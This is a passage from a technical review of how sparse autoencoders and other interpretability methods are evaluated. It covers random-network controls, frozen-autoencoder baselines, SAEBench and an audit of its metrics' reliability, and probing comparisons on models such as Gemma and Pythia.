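Real autoencoders have a milder form of the same problem. The team found that TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders both learn some latents that are active on more than about 10% of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. Controlling L0 doesn't prevent this, because L0 depends only on the average frequency, and many rare latents can offset a few very frequent ones. The team therefore added a term to JumpReLU's training penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. This removed most of the very frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly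 worse.

The team compared the designs on a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. The ordinary average showed no clear pattern, with Gated and TopK autoencoders slightly ahead of both kinds of JumpReLU. After weighting, nearly all the autoencoders scored worse as L0 increased, and the modified JumpReLU tended to beat the standard one. Gated autoencoders still had the best scores at low L0. Frequent latents generally had worse descriptions than rare ones at every level of sparsity.

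Weighting by frequency makes rare latents count for very little, just as rare features barely affect explained variance. A rare latent's description could be completely wrong while barely changing the weighted score. The weights also depend on the text, since a latent that is common in chat may be rare in web pages. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both the weighted and unweighted averages. They also plotted description scores against frequency, which shows more than either average.

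### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Whichever way researchers average the scores, they need to know what score a useless method would get. They can measure this with a random control, a version of the method or model in which random parts replace the learned ones. If the control scores about as well as the original, the metric isn't measuring what they hoped.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a study of image classifiers, set the precedent for such controls. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation is a variant that sets negative values to zero as the calculation passes backwards through the network, and produces cleaner pictures. Researchers had no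 correct maps to compare these with, and often relied on visual appeal when choosing a method.

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new saliency maps with the original at each stage. Gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, barely changed, even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

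In another test, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. On a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The team also showed that an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network, produces very similar pictures. A map that stays the same whatever a classifier has learned can't help anyone find the classifier's faults.

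For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of scaled versions of the image, still showed the outline of a bird after they randomized several blocks of layers. But each pixel's value also has a sign, which indicates whether the pixel counts for or against the classifier's answer. When the researchers included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. The outline came mainly from the image itself, so a comparison by eye would have missed the change.

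Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned whether the failures showed a fault in the saliency methods. In the standard dataset of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a correct map for a random network might well do the same. If the two maps match, the choice of task may be the cause.

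Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which they knew the correct saliency map. In one, each image was a pair of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and the right label depended only on the espresso. After training on this task, the network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both photographs. Guided Backpropagation passed this test as well as plain gradients did. Yona and Greenfeld accepted that a method unaffected by the model is useless for debugging it, but concluded that Guided Backpropagation may have failed earlier checks because of the tasks used, and that even a carefully run check may be too weak to show which of two methods is better.

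When a method gives similar results on a trained network and a random control, its output may therefore not depend on the network, or it may be detecting something the two networks have in common. Experiments on language models have produced results that are ambiguous in the same way.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to sparse autoencoders. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. The team used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also published the weights from before training, and compared five versions of each model:

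- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at initialization, before it had learned anything;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (these are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input);
- a noise control, in which the weights were the trained ones but each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

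With the noise control, "cat" in one sentence has nothing in common with "cat" in the next, so descriptions should fail completely.

The team trained a TopK autoencoder on each version at many layers, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 latents per activation dimension, allowed 32 to be active at once, and was trained on 100 million tokens. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the main score was AUROC on the fuzzing task.

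In the largest model, the trained and randomized versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap was narrower in larger models. Explained variance followed a similar pattern, with the randomized versions generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Repeating some of the experiments with a billion tokens gave similar results.

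One follow-up test suggests that description scores aren't very sensitive to the autoencoder either. On the billion-parameter model, the team trained a tiny autoencoder with 2 latents per entry and 4 active at once. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but the descriptions of its latents scored about as well as those from full-sized autoencoders.

Individual latents suggest why random models do so well. In one randomized version of the largest model, a latent was active on the word "tasks", and Llama described it as nouns referring mostly to tasks, responsibilities or jobs. In another, a latent was active on "Stark", in passages about Starkville, Tony Stark and a firm called Stark Raving Solutions. A random network gives the same token a similar activation each time, so a latent can detect that token even though the network has learned nothing about tasks or surnames. The description of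 the "tasks" latent makes it seem to detect a concept rather than a single token, and random test passages would rarely reveal the difference.

Heap and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of how this could survive many layers of random weights. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of directions plus noise, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

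$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The directions have changed from $\mathbf{D}$ to $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D}$, but the strengths $\mathbf{z}$ are the same and just as sparse. An autoencoder that finds them has found structure in the text that the random weights preserved. Real layers also include steps other than matrix multiplication. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with such steps, the output was easy to reconstruct sparsely even if the input was pure noise, so random networks may also create sparse structure. They leave open whether preserving or creating structure matters more.

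They did find a measure that separates trained models from random ones. For each latent, they took the passages where it was most active and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of a latent's activations across words is 0 if the latent is active only on "Stark" and 2 if it is equally active on four different words. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, which fits the expectation that later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomized models, it tended to be lower and did not increase. High entropy alone isn't a good sign, since the noise control had consistently high entropy and poor descriptions. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

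The experiment undermines the inference that an autoencoder with a high average score has found something the model learned. It doesn't show that autoencoders never find such things, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this. They first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title shifts the emphasis from the autoencoders to the metrics. The latents found in random models aren't necessarily spurious either. If a random model's activations mainly encode which token is present, then a "Stark" latent describes them correctly, just as a highlighted digit may be the correct map for a random classifier.

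Other studies with random controls have had different results. Heap and colleagues report that *Towards monosemanticity* found that description scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones. They also cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language may be a special case because individual words and the concepts they express are both rare, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

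A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reported that several sparse autoencoder researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, considered the result valid but partly due to the particular pipeline for writing and scoring descriptions. That is plausible, because a broad description easily passes a test against random text. Harder test passages might separate the models better. Marks had also never expected autoencoders to find a model's true features. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, he described them as a tool for "fancy clustering" with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. On that view, it is unsurprising that an autoencoder groups tokens when it has nothing else to group.

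### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse experiment in 2026. They left the language model alone and randomized parts of the autoencoder, which gave three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder's directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
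- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change, which fixes in advance what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The reasoning was that an autoencoder is supposed to contribute learned directions and activation patterns. If a metric measures the quality of these, fully trained autoencoders should score far higher than versions that could not learn them.

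The team trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and standard autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at five sparsity levels with L0 between 80 and 320. They repeated the comparison for BatchTopK and JumpReLU on layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where the dictionary had 131,072 latents. They trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

Besides explained variance and description scores, they used two tests from existing benchmarks. In sparse probing, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between examples with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a classifier on the top one or top five. In causal editing, they tried to change one fact about a subject without disturbing others. For example, they might replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check that the model now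 places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The editing score is the average of how well the intended fact changes and how well the others are preserved. The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
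|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In a sample of 200 latents from each version, the descriptions scored an average of 0.88 for the soft-frozen autoencoder and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Even in the frozen autoencoders, some latents appeared to stand for abstract concepts, with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

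Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders on all four kinds of test. In their headline comparison, the baselines score 0.79 against the trained autoencoders' 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, this comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline comes close on all four. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, while the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing.

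The gaps are also larger than they look, because guessing would score about 0.5 on the probing tests. With five latents, the fully trained autoencoder scores 0.35 above that level and the soft-frozen one scores 0.22 above it, less than two thirds as much. In the team's significance tests, which covered both models and all the frozen variants, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so some of the remaining differences may be real but too small to detect.

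Still, an autoencoder with random directions can get surprisingly close to a fully trained one, within 0.03, at probing with a single latent. The team thinks this is because a large dictionary is bound to contain some latents that happen to correlate with any given concept. Choosing the best of 73,728 latents will then find a fairly good one, whether or not training produced a latent for that concept.

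The causal editing scores are hard to interpret because an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of zero for the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone. Fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 on Llama, so the frozen baselines that matched them there were matching a score barely better than making no edit. One frozen JumpReLU autoencoder on Llama failed to train at all, with an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, and still scored 0.485 for editing. Only layer 12 of Gemma gives a meaningful comparison, and there the soft-frozen autoencoder did as well as the fully trained one.

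### How much the frozen autoencoders could still learn

Some of the baselines are more random than others. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and both the latent's description and its usefulness for probing depend on that. In both decoder baselines, the encoder was still trained. The frozen decoder's directions also reflected the data somewhat. In the version reported above, the team drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they tended to point where activations vary most. Matching the covariance raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

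The frozen encoder is therefore the relevant control for descriptions. It did much worse than the fully trained autoencoder, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Description scores evidently depend on whether an encoder has learned anything. The 30% is surprisingly high for latents whose responses were fixed at random, possibly because the activations came from a trained language model. Such a model may give similar activations to passages with related meanings, so even a random direction could pick out passages that have something in common.

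The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training, but it also has the most room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it has very little. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. That rules out a latent pointing almost exactly along the feature, but a latent can go part of the way. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction $\mathbf{d}_0$ allows

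$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_0$. If a feature happens to be perpendicular to the starting direction, as is nearly true of almost any feature in 2,304 dimensions, training can set $\mathbf{u}$ to that feature and reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. So a soft-frozen latent can be a diluted copy of a true feature, and its success doesn't show that the score is attainable without learning features.

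When the team tightened the limit to a minimum similarity of 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. They take this as further evidence that these two metrics are insensitive to what the directions have learned. Yet freezing the directions completely reduced editing to about 0.55, close to the floor. Most of the improvement in editing over frozen directions therefore comes from the 18 degrees of movement that the 0.95 limit still allows. Small adjustments to random directions may be enough to do well on the metric, or the autoencoder may learn the features through these adjustments. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

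Ordinary training may also work largely through small adjustments. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU autoencoder without restrictions, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, compared with a final value of 0.86, while most directions had barely moved from their random starting points. If autoencoders achieve most of their reconstruction this way, good reconstruction is weak evidence that any individual direction stands for a concept. Groups of latents could still represent concepts together, but Korznikov and colleagues reply that relying on groups would mean giving up the main uses of the method, because researchers label and steer latents one at a time.

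They present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders. They advise anyone proposing a new design to train all three baselines alongside it, with several training runs where possible, and to report the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each metric. The most relevant gap for descriptions is with the frozen encoder. For causal editing, it is with the fully frozen decoder, because edits reach the model through the decoder's directions.

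## SAEBench and the audit of its metrics

By 2024, researchers were comparing new autoencoder designs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of what that comparison misses. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could have a separate latent for every activation and reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token, but nobody would learn anything from it.

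SAEBench proposed eight metrics and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders trained for the paper. The autoencoders covered seven designs, dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. Each was trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M, with the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so that differences in score would reflect the design and not the data.

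| Metric | What a good score should mean |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well when it runs on the reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | Written descriptions predict when latents are active |
| Sparse probing | A few latents are enough to detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | General latents do not miss cases that specific latents have taken over |
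| RAVEL | Editing latents changes one fact about a subject and leaves the others alone |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes dangerous knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing the latents for a concept stops a classifier relying on it |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing the latents for a concept harms the detection of that concept only |

SAEBench does not combine its eight metrics into a single score, because users have different needs and any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

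### How the metrics work

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. As in the experiments with frozen autoencoders, the researchers train a classifier on only the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. The main results use $k=1$, the strictest test of whether one latent matches one concept.

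The absorption metric extends the first-letter test from *A is for Absorption*. The researchers use a linear probe to find a direction for "starts with S", then measure how much each active latent contributes to that direction on a given word. If the letter latent contributes 1 unit on "snake" and the "snake" latent contributes 3, the absorption score for that word is 3/4. The original test counted words on which the letter latent failed, and the new version also counts words on which it activates too weakly.

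RAVEL is the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues later ran on their frozen autoencoders. To make the model place Paris in Japan, the researchers train an on/off switch for each latent, which determines whether its value for "Paris" is replaced with its value for "Tokyo". Half the training examples reward changing the intended fact, and half reward preserving the others. The researchers report two scores, "cause" (the intended fact changes) and "isolation" (the other facts stay the same), and call their average the disentanglement score. A supervised method that learned its own directions for this task reached 0.87, which gives a rough idea of what is achievable.

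For unlearning, the researchers look for latents that activate often on weapons-related biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia. When one of these latents activates, they set it to a large negative value. They then give the model multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and about unrelated subjects like geography and American history. They try several settings, discard those that push accuracy on the unrelated questions below 99%, and report the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology among the rest. Both tests include only questions that the model originally answered correctly in every ordering of the options. Gemma-2-2B knew enough for only one of the existing unlearning test sets, so this metric's coverage is very narrow.

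SCR and TPP were new as benchmark metrics. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks*, had developed them from SHIFT, a method in which a person reads the descriptions of latents and deletes those that a classifier shouldn't be using. SCR automates the choice. The researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They set to zero the $n$ latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier, and then test the profession classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is

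$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{removed}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier that learned from balanced data. If these are 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, removing the latents has closed 40% of the gap.

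TPP doesn't require correlated labels. The researchers train one classifier for each of several professions, then remove the latents most relevant to one profession, such as attorneys. They take the drop in the attorney classifier's accuracy and subtract the average drop in the others. If the attorney classifier loses 25 percentage points and the others lose 3 on average, the result for attorneys is 0.22. The TPP score is the average of these results over all the professions.

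For both metrics, the researchers set latents to zero, whereas for unlearning they push them in some direction. Pushing a few latents hard can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others. Setting latents to zero should fully remove a concept only if those latents hold everything the autoencoder represents about it.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Reconstruction was a poor guide to the other scores. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best and Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven designs. But with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. (In a summary on the benchmark's website, they rated it only "near best" on sparse probing.) It led by about 30–40% on absorption and SCR.

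Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to describe, but most designs got worse on absorption and SCR as dictionary size increased. Matryoshka's absorption score worsened only slightly, and its SCR score generally improved. The team attributes the worse scores to larger dictionaries splitting concepts into ever narrower latents, and says Matryoshka's training keeps some latents general.

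Matryoshka's advantage shrank or disappeared in smaller dictionaries, and Matryoshka was often not the best design at an L0 above 200. The best score on single-latent probing went to the oldest design, the standard autoencoder, at an L0 above 200. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no advantage in SCR, possibly because such a small model has learned little about professions and demographics.

The SAEBench team concludes that gains on proxy metrics do not reliably translate into practical performance. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about a separate study, similarly reports that newer designs reconstruct better but are no better for probing in difficult conditions. But most of SAEBench's other metrics are proxies too. SCR and TPP measure changes in classifiers that the researchers build for the test, and the team acknowledges that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several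 of the tasks. The comparison establishes that the metrics disagree, but concluding that Matryoshka autoencoders are better also requires trusting the metrics on which they lead.

Early results suggested that some of those metrics could mislead. In the first version of the benchmark, from December 2024, standard autoencoders had relatively little absorption. After the team improved their training, standard autoencoders had the most absorption of any design. Karvonen and colleagues think the original ones did well because so many of their latents were dead. The team also compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-1B with others trained on an untrained copy of the same model. The trained model's autoencoders did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but the untrained model's did better on TPP. The team warned against reading much into this, since classifiers on the untrained model start from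 a lower accuracy and TPP measures only how far accuracy falls.

### Repeated runs on one autoencoder

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, tested SAEBench's metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). His audit covers sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and sae-probes, a variant of sparse probing added to the suite after publication. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one particular fault, and unlearning because it needs a chat model.

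He first ran each metric five times on the same autoencoder, a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Any difference between runs therefore comes from the evaluation, for example from which latents or texts it samples. In the table, the number after SCR or TPP is the number of latents removed.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
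|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
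| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column gives the smallest gap between two autoencoders, each scored once, that is unlikely to be noise. If each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With $\sigma$ known exactly, 95% of the gaps between equally good autoencoders would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$. But five runs give only a rough estimate, $s$, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

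$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For single-latent sparse probing, the version SAEBench emphasizes, $s$ is 0.009 and the threshold is 0.035. If one autoencoder scores 0.72 and another 0.75, the gap is weak evidence that the second is better, because two runs on the same autoencoder could differ by as much. This matters because Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing scores fell in a narrow range.

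Averaging several runs lowers the threshold for a meaningful gap. For $S$ runs of each autoencoder, Chanin's formula multiplies $s$ by $\sqrt{2/S}$ and by the t value for $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. This gives thresholds of about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five, somewhat higher than the $1.6s$ and $1.0s$ he quotes. With five runs of each autoencoder, the threshold for single-latent probing would therefore be about 0.013.

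TPP has a more serious problem. When it removes only 10 latents, its average score is 0.025 and its standard deviation is 0.010, so the minimum reliable difference, about 0.04, is larger than the score. This minimum also varies between autoencoders. SCR with 500 latents had a standard deviation of 0.060 on an autoencoder for GPT-2, nearly three times the figure in the table.

### Scores during training

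A low threshold shows only that a metric is repeatable. To see whether the metrics respond to improvement, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP often fell.

TPP declined for all four autoencoders with 50 or more latents removed and rose for all four with 10 or fewer removed. SCR declined for both BatchTopK autoencoders even with 10 latents removed, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. The SAEBench paper reports its main results at 20, but the BatchTopK scores fell at 20 too.

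Chanin says the declines imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one, which he considers absurd. That slightly overstates the result, since he measured the slopes only after the first 100 million tokens. Some aspects of an autoencoder could conceivably get worse with training, because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. But that would not explain why the same autoencoder's TPP score improves during training when the researchers remove 10 latents and worsens when they remove 50.

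Another question is whether the metrics can tell autoencoders apart. Researchers usually compare small variations on a design, so Chanin trained four versions of Matryoshka that differed in a single setting, the number of partial dictionaries that have to reconstruct the activation at each training step. He trained each version from three random starting points and scored it repeatedly during training. He then split the variance of each metric into three parts, due to the version, the starting point and the moment of measurement, and calculated

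$$\text{version share} = \frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{start}} + V_{\text{moment}}}$$

In simulations with random scores, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. On the real autoencoders, only seven of the 34 scores he examined exceeded 0.20. Four were basic statistics: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the proportion of latents that are alive. The others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. Seven overstates the number of distinct measures, because squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity all measure reconstruction in closely related ways.

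For single-latent sparse probing, the version accounted for 5% of the variance and the starting point for 71%. A different version scored best from each of the three starting points, so anyone who trained each version once would have picked the best one largely by luck.

The four versions may be so close in quality that even an ideal metric would barely separate them. Reconstruction separated them consistently, but better reconstruction does not necessarily mean better latents. The metrics did better on the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, which were deliberately very different. The average correlation between the rankings from different metrics was 0.44 for these autoencoders, compared with 0.08 for the similar versions. SAEBench can therefore detect large differences between designs, but most published improvements to autoencoders are small.

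### Agreement with known quality

Reconstruction scores were among the most discriminating in both experiments, but on artificial data good reconstruction often went with poor recovery of the true features. To check whether the metrics measured the right thing, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. He wrote artificial versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is active. Some tasks combined several features, because a human concept like "the letter L" might correspond to separate features for the capital and the small letter. Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real model, so he couldn't test either this way.

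For each metric, he ranked the autoencoders by score and used rank correlation to compare this ranking with their true quality. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. He measured quality by MCC, which compares the learned directions with the true ones, and by F1, which checks whether latents activate at the right times. He counted agreement with either as a success.

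| Metric | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing scores tracked MCC reasonably well but saturated near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

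SCR worked with 10 latents but ranked the autoencoders roughly backwards with 500. Even with 10, it scored a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin had built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three modified versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each correlation comes from only five trained autoencoders.

TPP with 10 latents was unrelated to MCC. The correlation rose to 0.42 when the task involved rare features that the autoencoders were too small to represent, but a measure of quality should not depend on those features. With 500 latents, TPP agreed with MCC, but at that setting it also fell throughout training on Gemma, so no setting passed all of Chanin's tests. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

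Of the five metrics on which Matryoshka led, that leaves RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. RAVEL's disentanglement score was stable, but nobody has checked it against known features, and the audit didn't cover absorption. The SCR result is still some evidence for Matryoshka, because a lead of 30–40% is probably too large to be evaluation noise, and at the 20 latents Karvonen and colleagues used, SCR still correlated positively with MCC on the main artificial dataset. Matryoshka also had the highest MCC in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, which independently supports the ranking, at least on artificial data. As of early October 2026, SAEBench's maintainers do not appear to have responded publicly to the audit.

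### Why sae-probes did best

Both sae-probes and ordinary sparse probing train a classifier on a few latents, but sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five, so its average depends less on any one dataset. Sae-probes also tunes regularization, a penalty on large weights that keeps the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. It does this by cross-validation, which trains classifiers with different penalties on part of the training data and chooses the penalty whose classifier best predicts the rest. With one latent, sae-probes had a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.009 for ordinary sparse probing. Chanin attributes the reduction to these two changes, although he did not test them separately.

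The metric still has trouble telling similar autoencoders apart. When it used one or five latents, differences between versions of the Matryoshka autoencoder explained only about a quarter of the variance in scores. With 16 latents, a different version scored best from each starting point. The metric's 113 datasets consist of real text, whose true features are unknown, so the comparison with known features tested only a similar metric built on artificial data.

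In a further control, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder among its latents, so that each latent still activated on the same inputs but had another latent's direction. Adding the "legal terminology" latent's direction to an activation might now add the direction for French cookery. RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR fell from 0.21 to zero. The scores for sae-probes (0.881), ordinary sparse probing and automated interpretability did not change, because all three use only the encoder.

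Chanin also replaced the autoencoder with a random one of the same sparsity, which scored 0.745 on sae-probes. Someone who hadn't run this control might think that score came from a weak but working autoencoder. If researchers follow his advice to drop SCR and TPP, RAVEL will be the only metric left in the audit that can detect a scrambled decoder.

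## Probing: sparse autoencoders against logistic regression

SAEBench compares autoencoders with one another, so even the best of them could be less useful than a method that needs no autoencoder. In early 2025, two research teams tested this possibility on classification tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the teams were not fully independent.

Both teams expected a classifier built on autoencoder latents to learn from fewer examples than a dense probe and to keep working on text written in a different style. A dense probe is a linear probe that uses every entry of the activation, so it has thousands of weights to set. Suppose it is trained to detect legal threats from 20 labelled emails. Many combinations of weights will classify all 20 correctly, and some will rely on accidents, such as the threatening emails in the sample being longer. If an autoencoder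 has a latent for legal threats, a classifier needs only that latent and a threshold, so it should be less likely to rely on such accidents.

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, so their latents contain less information than the original activations. With plenty of good data, a dense probe can learn to ignore coincidental patterns in the training data and should outperform a probe trained on the latents. Probes trained on latents should be most competitive when data are scarce or faulty, or when new inputs differ from the training examples.

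### 113 datasets and five baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The tasks, which later became the basis of the sae-probes metric, range from simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether the second half of a passage follows logically from the first. For each text, they recorded the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B and got similar results.

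They trained five kinds of baseline on the activations:

- logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, which chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable;
- PCA regression, which applies logistic regression to the main directions in which the activations vary;
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
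- a small neural network.

To build a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe, they selected the top $k$ latents by the difference in average value between positive and negative training examples, as in SAEBench's sparse probing. They then trained logistic regression on those latents, with $k$ set to 16 or 128.

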